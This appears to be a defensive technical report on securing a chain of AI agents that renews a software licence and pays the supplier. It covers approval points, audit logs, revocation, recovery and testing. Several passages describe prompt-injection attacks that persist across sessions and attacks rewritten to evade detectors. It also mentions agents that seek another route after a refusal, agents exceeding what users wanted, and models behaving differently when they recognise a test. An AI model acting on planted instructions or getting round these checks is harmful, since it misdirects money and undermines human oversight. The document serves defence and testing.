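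In Wu's tests, queries with this protection took 21.8 to 144 times as long as direct ones, and the gateway accepted only 55 per cent of 40 database queries written by a language model. The protection limits the number of facts released, not what someone can infer from them. With the default limits, an agent could work out a 64-bit number exactly by asking 64 well-chosen questions. Each separately approved task gets a fresh allowance, so someone still has to notice if the company keeps approving similar tasks.

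For the renewal, limiting the records agent to one supplier's contracts already removes most of the need for such checks. A simple counter could also alert a buyer if agents opened an unusual number of contracts in a week.

### Accumulation across sessions

The one hostile variant that got past Muruaga's checks split the attack across sessions. In the renewal, the planner could read the ceiling on Monday and save it in its notes. On Tuesday, a new session could read the notes and message the supplier. The software would allow the message because Tuesday's record doesn't show the planner reading the purchase request.

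*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tested attacks that used saved files to carry malicious influence from one session to the next. The attacks succeeded in 64.7 per cent of 1,890 runs across seven agent configurations. In 53.0 per cent of the runs, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might have had no reason to suspect an attack. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that many agents resist a single unsafe instruction much better than a gradual attack made of plausible steps.

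Giving a model the complete history may not be enough. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared three detectors on 26 attacks spread over many sessions. Another model then rewrote parts of the attacks to make individual sessions look harmless. The last column shows false alarms on 14 harmless scenarios designed to resemble attacks.

| Detector | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | False alarms |
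|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| Reads every message at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| Reads up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The complete history fitted easily within the model's context, so missing text does not explain the failures. Azarafrooz suggests that the volume of ordinary activity hides the few messages that matter. The rewriting specifically targeted the detector that judges sessions separately, so its decline is unsurprising. The test is small, and all three detectors used the same Claude model. The results are reasonable evidence that selecting what to remember can help, but the best detector still missed seven rewritten attacks.

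Ordinary software can keep more dependable totals when the company knows what to count. Suppose the payment agent can pay up to $600 above each quote, and suppliers learn to charge the extra $600. Over 40 renewals a year, the company would lose $24,000 without any payment exceeding its limit. A running total of charges above the original quotes would reveal this after a few renewals. The company should keep that total by supplier and by department, because a per-session total would reset to zero with each new session.

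Some records also need an expiry date. If reading the ceiling once barred every later session from messaging the supplier, the company could never negotiate with it again. But clearing the record as soon as the licence is paid for would be too early, because the supplier could still use the old ceiling to set next year's price. Keeping the ceiling inside the payment tool avoids this problem, because no agent sees the figure.

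## Human approval, records and recovery

Software can compare an account number with a supplier record, but it cannot tell whether the supplier has changed banks, so someone has to call the supplier and ask. The company therefore must decide which steps need a person's approval, and prepare for a wrong payment that both the software and the person miss.

### Choosing the approval points

Four kinds of step usually justify an interruption:

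- **Irreversible:** paying the supplier.
- **Costly:** accepting a quote well above last year's price.
- **Outward-facing:** sending the supplier anything beyond the agreed fields.
- **Outside the usual pattern:** paying an account that the company has not used before.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to sort the calls. Software blocks calls that match a deny rule, allows those that match an allow rule, and sends the rest to a person. The renewal's enforcement point instead refuses calls that no rule covers. This keeps new tools from adding to the approver's queue, but it means the company has to decide in advance where to require approval.

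Engineers who dislike approval prompts still keep some of them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes one who lets an automated check handle approvals for all of his own coding, but approves each review himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf.

The number of approval requests matters as much as their content. Suppose a large company runs 50 chains a day with 40 tool calls each. Requiring approval for every call would produce 2,000 requests a day, or almost 17 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Requiring it only at two irreversible steps in each chain would produce 100 requests, which would take 3 hours and 20 minutes at two minutes each. At two requests per renewal, a company with 40 renewals a year would have 80 requests a year.

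### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, up from the 93 per cent in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

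Anthropic also measured attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses a language model to judge each action blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It missed only 6 that a tester caught, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to just under 90 per cent.

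Anthropic sells the product this comparison favours, and the testers were not working on their own projects. A buyer responsible for a payment might read more carefully. Still, the early figure of 17 per cent suggests that asking less often is not enough. Software should make every comparison it can before a person sees the request.

In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of these cases, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

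Handoffs make permission harder to judge because a sub-agent receives the planner's instruction as though it came from the user. Anthropic therefore checks each task before the planner hands it over, while it is still clear that an agent chose it. A second check covers the sub-agent's actions when it returns the result.

People seem to engage more with decisions they can understand. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they want different work, not because it is unsafe, so the difference is not a direct measure of vigilance. Approving a renewal plan is worthwhile, but the payment still needs separate approval because the account number may not be known when the manager sees the plan.

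### What an approval screen must show

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases users let actions through automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information. A typical prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the files. An approver in a chain has even less information, because the request may have passed through several agents.

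The screen should therefore give the original request, the agents that passed it on, the exact effect and the source of each important value. For a payment to an account that has recently changed, it could look like this:

```
APPROVE THIS PAYMENT?     Hard to reverse once sent

WARNING     The supplier's account changed 4 days ago.
            There is no record of a confirmation call.

Effect      Pay $4,200 to the account ending 7731
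            Last year: $4,050 to the account ending 2208
Source      Account: supplier record, edited from an email
            Amount: signed quote from the supplier
Product     Code matches the contract register
Request     Filed by the manager, limit $5,000
Passed on   Manager > planner > payment agent
```

Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the company's records, because the planner might read a false notice and describe the new account as verified. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from its automated check so that the agent cannot argue for approval, and a human approver needs similar protection.

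The line about reversibility follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?*, which also observes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the approver refuses this payment, the refusal should apply to every agent in the run. An approval should be valid only once, and only for this account and amount.

### Records that can rebuild a run

An investigator needs to reconstruct what each agent received, what it chose and where the values came from. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a collection of failed agent runs assembled for research on tracing errors. The following fields combine those in TraceElephant with the audit fields that Surapani and colleagues recommend.

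| Field | Entry for the licence payment |
|---|---|
| Run, step and previous step | One identifier for the renewal, and links between its steps |
| Time | When the payment agent made the call and when the bank replied |
| Actor | The payment agent, with the versions of its model, prompt and tools |
| Authority | The manager, each later grant, its scope and its expiry time |
| Input | The full instruction and other material the agent received |
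| Decision | The chosen tool, account number and amount |
| Source of each value | The entry in the supplier record and the signed quote |
| Check and approval | The rule applied, its result, the approver and the screen they saw |
| Result | The bank's reply and payment reference |
| Outside messages | The signed originals exchanged with the supplier |

Logs that record only which tools ran and whether they succeeded are much less useful. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) created a fault that closely resembles a payment to the wrong account. An agent selects a valid reference to the wrong record, later software follows it correctly, and a final check finds that the wrong record has changed. Five models then tried to identify the step where the error began.

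With full records, the models found the step where the failure originated between 34 and 97 per cent of the time. With only the generic fields of OpenTelemetry, a widely used logging standard, they still detected almost every failure but found its origin at most 0.5 per cent of the time. Removing only the content of the decisions reduced their accuracy in locating the origin to zero. This was partly due to the test's design, because pairs of runs with different origins became identical without that content. But on real failures from TraceElephant, the same models found the right step 10 to 24 per cent of the time with full content and never without it.

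Detailed logs create a privacy problem because they contain contracts, personal data and the price ceiling. Surapani and colleagues suggest encrypting selected fields, restricting who may read them and limiting how long the company keeps them. The agents should not be able to read or edit the logs.

If every message between the company and the supplier carries the same random run identifier, the two organisations can match their separate logs later without revealing anything in the meantime. The contract should require both to preserve and share the relevant entries after an incident. Surapani and colleagues still consider matching logs across organisations an open problem.

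### What linked hashes and signatures prove

A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes. To link the entries in a log, the software includes the previous code in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. If someone later changes the account number in step 12, the codes for step 12 and every later step no longer match.

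The logging system should also sign each code with a key that the agents cannot use. As with InterSAGE's records, an outside party should hold a recent code in case an intruder steals the key. If the system sends one out every hour, the intruder can rewrite only the past hour of records without being detected.

Hashes can also link grants of authority. In Patil's design, each delegation token contains the hash of the one before it. An investigator can follow these links from the payment back to the manager, with one lookup for each handoff.

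None of this proves what anyone intended. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a key's holder signed something from proof that a person understood and wanted the eventual effect. The manager's signature may authorise payments up to $5,000 without showing that the manager wanted to pay this account.

The agent's reasons are also uncertain. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) points out that many commercial models do not expose their reasoning, which limits investigators to the observable record. If investigators ask the agent afterwards, it generates a new explanation that may be plausible but wrong. A better test is to rerun the step many times in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the suspicious text. If the agent chooses the wrong account only when the text is present, the text probably caused the choice.

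### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failures from 127 groups of agents. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

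The best automated method identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time, but none identified the exact step more than 14.2 per cent of the time. Newer models do better. In October, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of the same benchmark. In November, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presented a small program that learns from labelled failures to rank the steps of a run.

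| Source of result | Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, about 9 steps | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, about 29 steps | Claude Opus 5 | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, about 29 steps | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant, full records | Agent that searches the record | 65.9% | 30.3% |
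| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant | RecordRoute | Not reported | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | Who&When Pro, errors inserted by researchers | RecordRoute | 85.1% | 88.5% |

The high score in the last row is a poor guide to real incidents. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that inserting errors can leave clues in the text. For one agent in Who&When Pro, choosing the last step with any recorded reasoning found the error 99.7 per cent of the time. The scores on longer Who&When runs have a different weakness. The percentages imply a test set of only 28 runs, and the two Claude models differ by one run at finding the step.

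Better records make tracing more accurate. On TraceElephant, step accuracy fell from 30 to 17 per cent when Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Letting the tracing agent rerun parts of the task raised accuracy to 33 per cent.

Trained tracers also struggle with unfamiliar systems. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *ASCon* that their model found the right step 63 per cent of the time on data similar to its training set, but only 20 per cent of the time on Who&When. Giving its predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised that model's score from 22 to 43 per cent. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent frameworks it had not seen, it found the right step 49 per cent of the time, about as often as always choosing the last step.

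These tools are useful for deciding what to read first. On another set of real failures, RecordRoute's top three suggestions included the faulty step 78 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a simple keyword search. A company should not discipline an employee or blame a supplier on this evidence.

People can also disagree about which step counts as responsible. Suppose the research agent reports a planted account number and a later check fails to reject it. The company needs to fix both steps, but the research agent's report is the responsible one under Zhang and colleagues' definition, while Chen and colleagues would blame the check because it was supposed to catch such errors.

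If the log records the source of each value, ordinary software can find where a wrong account number first appeared and follow it to the payment. This is more reliable than asking a model to trace the number.

### Stopping the run

Once someone has good reason to suspect a harmful run, the usual order is:

1. **Stop new handoffs and consequential calls.** If the planner can still issue grants, it can replace each credential that the company cancels.
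2. **Revoke credentials down the chain.** Start with the grant to the planner, then cancel everything derived from it, including access at other companies.
3. **Preserve the records.** Copy the logs, agents' contexts, memories and relevant web pages before restarting anything. An attacker may already be changing the pages.
4. **Reverse what can be reversed.** Begin with whatever will soon become permanent.
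5. **Tell the other organisations.** Give them the run identifier, the affected credentials and the times, so that they can stop related activity and save their own records.

If money is moving, several people should share the response, so that someone can call the bank at once even if an engineer is still stopping the agents. The person on duty should be able to stop the chain without first proving what happened. Before the Hugging Face breach, on-call staff at OpenAI let an evaluation continue after an early alert.

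### Short-lived credentials or central revocation

A short-lived credential limits the damage even if nobody notices a problem. Services can check it without contacting a central server, so an outage of that server doesn't stop the chain. But the credential keeps working until it expires, even after someone notices a problem. If an agent makes two calls a minute, a credential that is valid for another 30 minutes allows up to 60 more calls.

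Central revocation can stop the next call, but only if each service checks with the revocation server that the credential is still valid. This check adds a delay, and if the server fails, the company has to choose between stopping work and accepting credentials that it may have cancelled.

Patil varies the revocation check according to risk. High-risk tools check for revocation before every call, so they accept no new calls after one. Medium-risk tools check at fixed intervals. With an interval of five minutes, the agent in the example could make at most 10 more calls. Low-risk calls continue, and the company reviews them later.

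For the renewal, the payment tool should check centrally and refuse to pay if it gets no answer. A few hours' delay normally costs less than a payment to a thief. The research agent can use short-lived credentials to read public pages.

Neither method reverses what an agent has already done or erases what it has learned. If the company revokes the records agent's access, the contract text remains in the planner's context, and a payment already at the bank may still go through. Surapani and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes how to stop sub-agents, pending calls and the use of cached data after access is revoked.

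### Reversing and compensating

Reversal restores the earlier state, for example by recovering a deleted file from a backup. A compensating action leaves the original step in place and offsets some of its harm. A company should choose these remedies before it gives an agent a tool, because some steps have no good remedy and may need a person's approval.

| Step that went wrong | Possible reversal | Compensating action |
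|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong account | Recall by the bank, if the money is still there | Pay the supplier separately and try to recover the loss |
| Purchase of the wrong edition | Cancellation, if the supplier agrees | Exchange it and pay any difference |
| Price ceiling sent to the supplier | None | Get a rival quote and set a new ceiling next year |
| False account saved in the planner's notes | Restore the earlier notes | Check every run that read the false entry |

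The agent that caused the problem should not carry out the remedy, because the hostile text may still be in its context. A refund or second payment needs the same limits as any other payment, and as with any payment, a timeout does not prove that it failed.

When several steps need undoing, it usually makes sense to work backwards. For example, the company would cancel a wrong licence before deleting the supplier account used to buy it, since cancelling may require that account.

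### A licence payment to the wrong account

Suppose a thief posing as the supplier emails new bank details to the company on Friday, and a clerk enters them in the supplier record without calling to confirm them. On Tuesday, the planner gets a genuine quote for $4,200. The payment agent uses the account on file, so every condition in the payment rule passes. The buyer approves the payment on a screen that shows only the supplier's name and the amount. On Thursday morning, the supplier calls to ask why it has not been paid.

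| Time on Thursday | Action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | A buyer calls the supplier on the number from the original contract | The thief may have changed the number in the supplier record too |
| 09:15 | Finance asks the bank to recall the payment | The thief may not have withdrawn the money yet |
| 09:15 | An engineer stops all agent payments and new handoffs | Other runs may use the same false account |
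| 09:25 | The engineer revokes open grants that allow payments to this supplier | Tuesday's token has expired, but later runs may have their own |
| 09:35 | Security staff copy the logs, the email and the history of the supplier record | They need to know who changed what |
| 09:50 | Finance searches for other payments to the account | The thief may have impersonated more than one supplier |
| 10:15 | The company gives the supplier and the bank the details and reports the fraud to the police | The thief may be targeting the supplier's other customers |

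The log shows that the account number came from the supplier record, and the record's history shows that it came from Friday's email. Replacing the payment agent's model would therefore not prevent another loss. The company needs to enforce the confirmation call and show recent account changes on the approval screen.

The bank may recover all, some or none of the $4,200. Meanwhile, the licence could expire, so the buyer asks the supplier for a short extension. Finance restores the old account number after confirming it by phone. The payment tool closed the original purchase request on Tuesday, so the manager has to file a new one before the company can pay the supplier.

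## Testing the chain and judging whether it is secure

After the misdirected payment, the company has to decide whether the repaired chain is safe to restart. It should have made a similar decision before the first payment. Both decisions need tests, with pass marks that the company sets before it sees the results.

### Four layers of tests

Testing the smallest parts first makes sense because a faulty rule is easier to find on its own than in a run of forty steps. The tests should use a copy of the bank's interface, an invented supplier and a network with no route to real systems. In both Anthropic's and AISI's hacking exercises, agents acted against real organisations.

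| Layer | What the tester does | Example | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each enforcement rule | Sends calls straight to the enforcement point | A payment of $5,000.01 against a $5,000 ceiling | The tool makes a forbidden payment or refuses a valid one |
| Each handoff | Presents altered, expired and cancelled grants | The payment agent tries to pay after the manager cancels | A bad grant works, or a good one does not |
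| Whole chain, hostile inputs | Plants attacks wherever an outsider can write | A new account number on the supplier's page | Money or data goes to the wrong place |
| Whole chain, one compromised agent | Replaces an agent with an attacker that holds its credentials | The planner tries to pay a stranger | The damage exceeds the estimated blast radius |

The tester checks the payment rule by starting with a call that meets every condition and then breaking one condition at a time. In other tests, the tester takes the supplier record offline or sends two payments for the same purchase request at once. Most of these tests need only one run because no model takes part. The test with simultaneous payments needs many runs because a fault may depend on the timing.

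Surapani and colleagues outline a useful handoff test. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but cancels the task after 45 minutes. Queries made before the cancellation must succeed, and a query at minute 50 must fail. The test also covers a query still running at cancellation and an agent that saved its credentials to use later. In the renewal, the equivalent is a manager cancelling the purchase request while a payment is waiting for approval.

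The tester should plant hostile input in each place where the map shows that outsiders can write. A hijacked chain can still return a normal answer, so the tester then inspects the test bank account, the outgoing messages and the planner's notes. Other runs should contain accidental faults, such as two editions with similar names or a lost reply from the bank.

The compromised-agent tests do not cover how the attacker got in. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe such a compromise in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026). An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that a procurement agent uses and inherits the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend multi-agent red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and chaos testing,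 in which they deliberately break parts of the system.

A person who knows the whole design should script the compromised agent's actions, much as Muruaga inserted attack calls directly. If the renewal's limits work, a compromised planner can still waste money on an open purchase request, but only by paying the genuine supplier no more than the ceiling.

### Three measures to report together

AgentDojo, which many of the studies in earlier sections used, reports three measures. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist prompt injection, defines them as follows:

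- **Utility:** the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack:** the share of users' tasks that it completes when someone does.
- **Attack success rate:** the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

A single run can count towards both of the last two. If the chain renews the right licence and also sends the contract to a stranger, the manager and the attacker both get what they wanted.

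If only the attack success rate were reported, a system that does nothing would get a perfect score. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL scored zero on all three measures in the tests published with *AgentDyn*, so it stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. Utility under attack also matters because an attacker may only want to stop the work. A planted notice that makes every renewal fail could leave the company without its software, even though no money is stolen.

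Surapani and colleagues recommend also measuring the false denial rate, the share of legitimate calls that the system refuses. They say studies almost always omit it. The rate helps a company find out why utility has fallen. If the completion rate is low but there are few false denials, the problem is probably in the model or the plan rather than the rules.

### What the standard benchmarks leave out

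AgentDojo simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attack text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it, for example in the body of an email. Ordinary code, rather than a language model, then checks whether money moved or a message went out.

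*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request. This shows whether the agent is able to do the task, because an agent that resists an attack only through lack of ability could otherwise be mistaken for a secure one.

AgentDojo launched with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases. Version 1.2.1 has 949 attack cases, of which 560 involve office tasks and only 144 involve banking tasks. The banking results are therefore more useful than the overall average to a company interested in payments.

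Agent Security Bench (ASB) compares attacks and defences across various scenarios where agents use tools. According to *AgentDyn*, each ASB task takes one step, involves one application and shows the agent at most three tools. AgentDojo's tasks average about three steps. Neither benchmark includes handoffs between agents or tasks that cross from one company to another.

Some newer tests fill part of this gap. *AgentDyn* has 60 longer tasks involving GitHub, shopping and daily life, with 560 attack cases. *StepGuard* (2026) notes that some of *AgentDyn*'s tasks contain helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence cannot succeed by ignoring all outside text. *AutoDojo* reports that only 18 of the 60 requests are fully specified. Half leave a parameter unspecified, much as a request to renew a licence leaves out the supplier's account number.

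*Bad Memory* (2026) covers attacks that persist between sessions, which AgentDojo does not test. The paper compares them to stored cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website saves hostile code and serves it to later visitors. A company can test for such attacks by planting an account number in the planner's notes, removing the original web page and starting a new session.

*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) examines attacks that unfold in stages and compares existing benchmarks. In that comparison, one benchmark includes attacks that travel through workflows, memory and handoffs, and another has five families of attack that develop over several interactions. Many benchmarks run their own simplified agent, so their results may not apply to the software a company uses.

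Tests of agents working across organisations are the least developed. Surapani and colleagues sketch one in which a company's agent asks another company's agent to verify an invoice. In the hostile version, the second agent tries to use its token to read the first company's internal records. They also recommend a multi-agent test suite that labels which calls are authorised, but this is still a proposal. For now, a company has to write its own tests for interactions between its agents and its supplier's.

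Testing against a fixed list of attacks overstates safety because developers can adjust a defence until it stops every attack on the list, while a real attacker keeps changing the attack until it works.

### Public competitions and current models

Paying people to invent new attacks gives a more realistic picture. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a competition sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

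Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded in 27.1 per cent of user sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks that came directly from the user. For prohibited actions, the session rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. About 3.4 per cent of individual attempts succeeded (62,000 out of 1.8 million), so a success rate means little unless readers know what was counted.

Gray Swan then chose 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models. The attacks produced 20 to 60 per cent of the forbidden behaviours with one attempt at each, depending on the model, and nearly all of them with ten attempts for most models. The attacks were selected for strength and the models are now old, but the increase from one attempt to ten is a reason to test each attack more than once.

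The later competition, with 464 participants, produced much lower success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports rates per attempt from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers were not running out of new attacks that worked.

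Participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew which tool call they needed to cause, while real attackers usually know less. But participants could not continue the conversation after the agent replied, which a malicious sales agent could do. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026 and has organised a three-week bounty for attacks on production agent software.

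Developers publish their own results too. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against OpenAI's Terra and 2.94 per cent against its Luna. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The 8.5 per cent result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is too old to be a guide to Google's current models.

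A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent of those for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic does not say how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits examined general behaviour rather than prompt injection.

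Realistic names, prices and web pages make it harder for a model to recognise a test. The tests of rules and grants avoid this problem because they don't involve a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose the company runs 300 attacks and none succeeds. If each attack has probability p of succeeding, and the attacks are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

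(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If no attacks succeed in a test, the result is consistent with an attack success rate of up to roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent would therefore take about 3,000 trials with no successful attacks. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is consistent with a rate of up to about 2.3 per cent if those scenarios are a random sample of what the model will face.

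Repeating the same attack gives weaker evidence than trying different ones. If the 300 trials are 30 attacks run ten times each, and the model responds the same way every time, the company has in effect run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is almost 10 per cent. Even 300 different attacks support a conclusion only about attacks of the same kind.

A low rate can also become a high one when an attacker keeps trying. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

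1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Figures for different models are therefore hard to compare unless they cover the same number of attempts. Opus 5's 2.0 per cent in Gray Swan's test allowed for 15 attempts. If Sol's 3.77 per cent applied independently to each attempt, it would be about 44 per cent after 15. The tests also used different scenarios and attacks, so this does not show that Sol is the weaker model.

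Ordinary tasks need the same care. If the chain completes 38 of last year's 40 renewals, its long-run completion rate could be anywhere from about 83 to 99 per cent.

For a payment chain, the loss from one successful attack matters as much as the success rate. If attackers targeted all 40 renewals in a year and 1 per cent of the attacks worked, the company could expect 0.4 successful attacks. The expected annual loss would be at most about $1,900 with a limit of $4,800 per payment, but could be $160,000 with the original access to $400,000. Narrowing the bank credential is much cheaper than running enough tests to prove an equally large improvement in the model.

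### Turning official guidance into acceptance questions

None of the official guidance written specifically for agents is binding. The six agencies describe their document as general advice, and recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and increasing the agents' access in stages. A licence payment is low-risk only if the limits work, and contracts may be sensitive even if they do. A company that uses agents for these tasks anyway should record who accepted the risk and why.

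The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to identify agents, delegate authority to them and link their actions to people. Their draft initially leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, which would exclude the supplier's sales agent. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), and in November NIST was still planning a project to demonstrate solutions. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (CDO Magazine, 2026) reports that a separate NIST initiative supports international standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security.

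The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025 by a community that lists software risks, is also voluntary. *Bad Memory* notes that the list ranks hijacking an agent's goal first and treats poisoning its persistent memory as a separate risk. Such a list helps testers notice a type of attack missing from their tests, but it doesn't set a pass mark.

The EU AI Act is binding and requires high-risk systems to have automatic logs and human oversight, including the ability to interrupt the system. Surapani and colleagues emphasise that it prescribes these outcomes, not a particular design. High-risk fields include employment, healthcare and law enforcement, so a licence renewal probably falls outside them. Data protection law still applies if the contracts or logs contain personal data. A company can also make voluntary guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into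 the contract.

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorising what agents do. The table lists each as a question for the renewal, with the closest advice from the six agencies.

| Requirement | Acceptance question | Six agencies' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Do the system's own records link every payment to a named manager? | Give each agent its own cryptographic identity |
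| Explicit delegation | Can a reviewer read exactly what the planner allowed the payment agent to do? | Record the chain of grants |
| Attenuation | Is each sub-agent's authority no wider than the planner's? | Give agents minimal privileges and stop them from changing their own |
| Aggregation bounds | Can permitted steps together reveal more than the task requires? | Watch for unusual patterns |
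| Temporal validity | Does cancelling the request stop payments that are already waiting? | Use credentials that expire when the job ends |
| Runtime enforcement | Does software outside the model check every payment? | Check identity and authority for each request |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Can an agent change the record of its actions? | Give agents no write access to logs |

The two lists agree on most points but differ on aggregation. The agencies warn that agents may combine tools in unexpected ways, but they recommend monitoring rather than limits. Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, but don't propose an answer. Surapani and colleagues found that each type of mechanism meets this requirement only partly or not at all.

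A platform may not meet all seven requirements on its own. Surapani and colleagues assessed the documentation for MCP with OAuth and for Amazon's Bedrock Agents, and found nothing in either that narrows authority at each handoff or limits aggregation. Their hypothetical A2A workflow between two companies met none of the seven, though a real one with extra controls could do better.

The seven requirements concern authority, so the acceptance test must also cover ordinary accuracy, poisoned memory and recovery. The six agencies' advice to test incident response is useful for recovery. The agencies also say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action.

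### The acceptance decision for the licence renewal

Surapani and colleagues ask for evidence such as a policy file, a log extract or a test result in answer to each question, because an assurance from the development team is not enough. Suppose the company's tests produce these results:

| Question | Pass mark | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chain complete ordinary renewals? | At least 90% | 38 of last year's 40; the other two went to a buyer | Pass |
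| Do hostile inputs cause a wrong payment? | None in 300 different attacks | None | Pass |
| Does the chain keep working under attack? | At least 85% | 276 of 300 renewals completed | Pass |
| Can staff trace each payment to a manager? | Every payment | Staff traced 20 of 20 using the logs | Pass |
| Can an agent read or widen its authority beyond its grant? | No successful attempt | The system refused all 24 attempts and accepted 24 valid calls | Pass |
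| Does cancellation stop a waiting payment? | Every time | The test bank received no payment in 50 trials | Pass |
| Can a payment avoid the enforcement point? | No route | The test bank refused every direct call | Pass |
| Can an agent alter the logs? | No | The system refused an attempt by each agent | Pass |
| Can a false account in the planner's notes redirect a later payment? | No | A new session paid the account on file | Pass |
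| Can permitted steps reveal contract terms to the supplier? | No route | A compromised planner sent last year's discount through the research agent | **Fail** |
| Can staff stop all payments quickly? | Within 10 minutes | They took 6 minutes in a drill | Pass |

The failed test used a route already on the map, through the search box on the supplier's website. A company policy restricted what web addresses could contain, but the search box sent its text in the body of the request, which the policy did not cover.

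Ten passes do not make up for this failure, because an attacker needs only one open route, so the company does not deploy the full chain. It removes the research agent's ability to submit forms, which the agent doesn't need for reading price pages, and configures the enforcement point to block any web request with a body.

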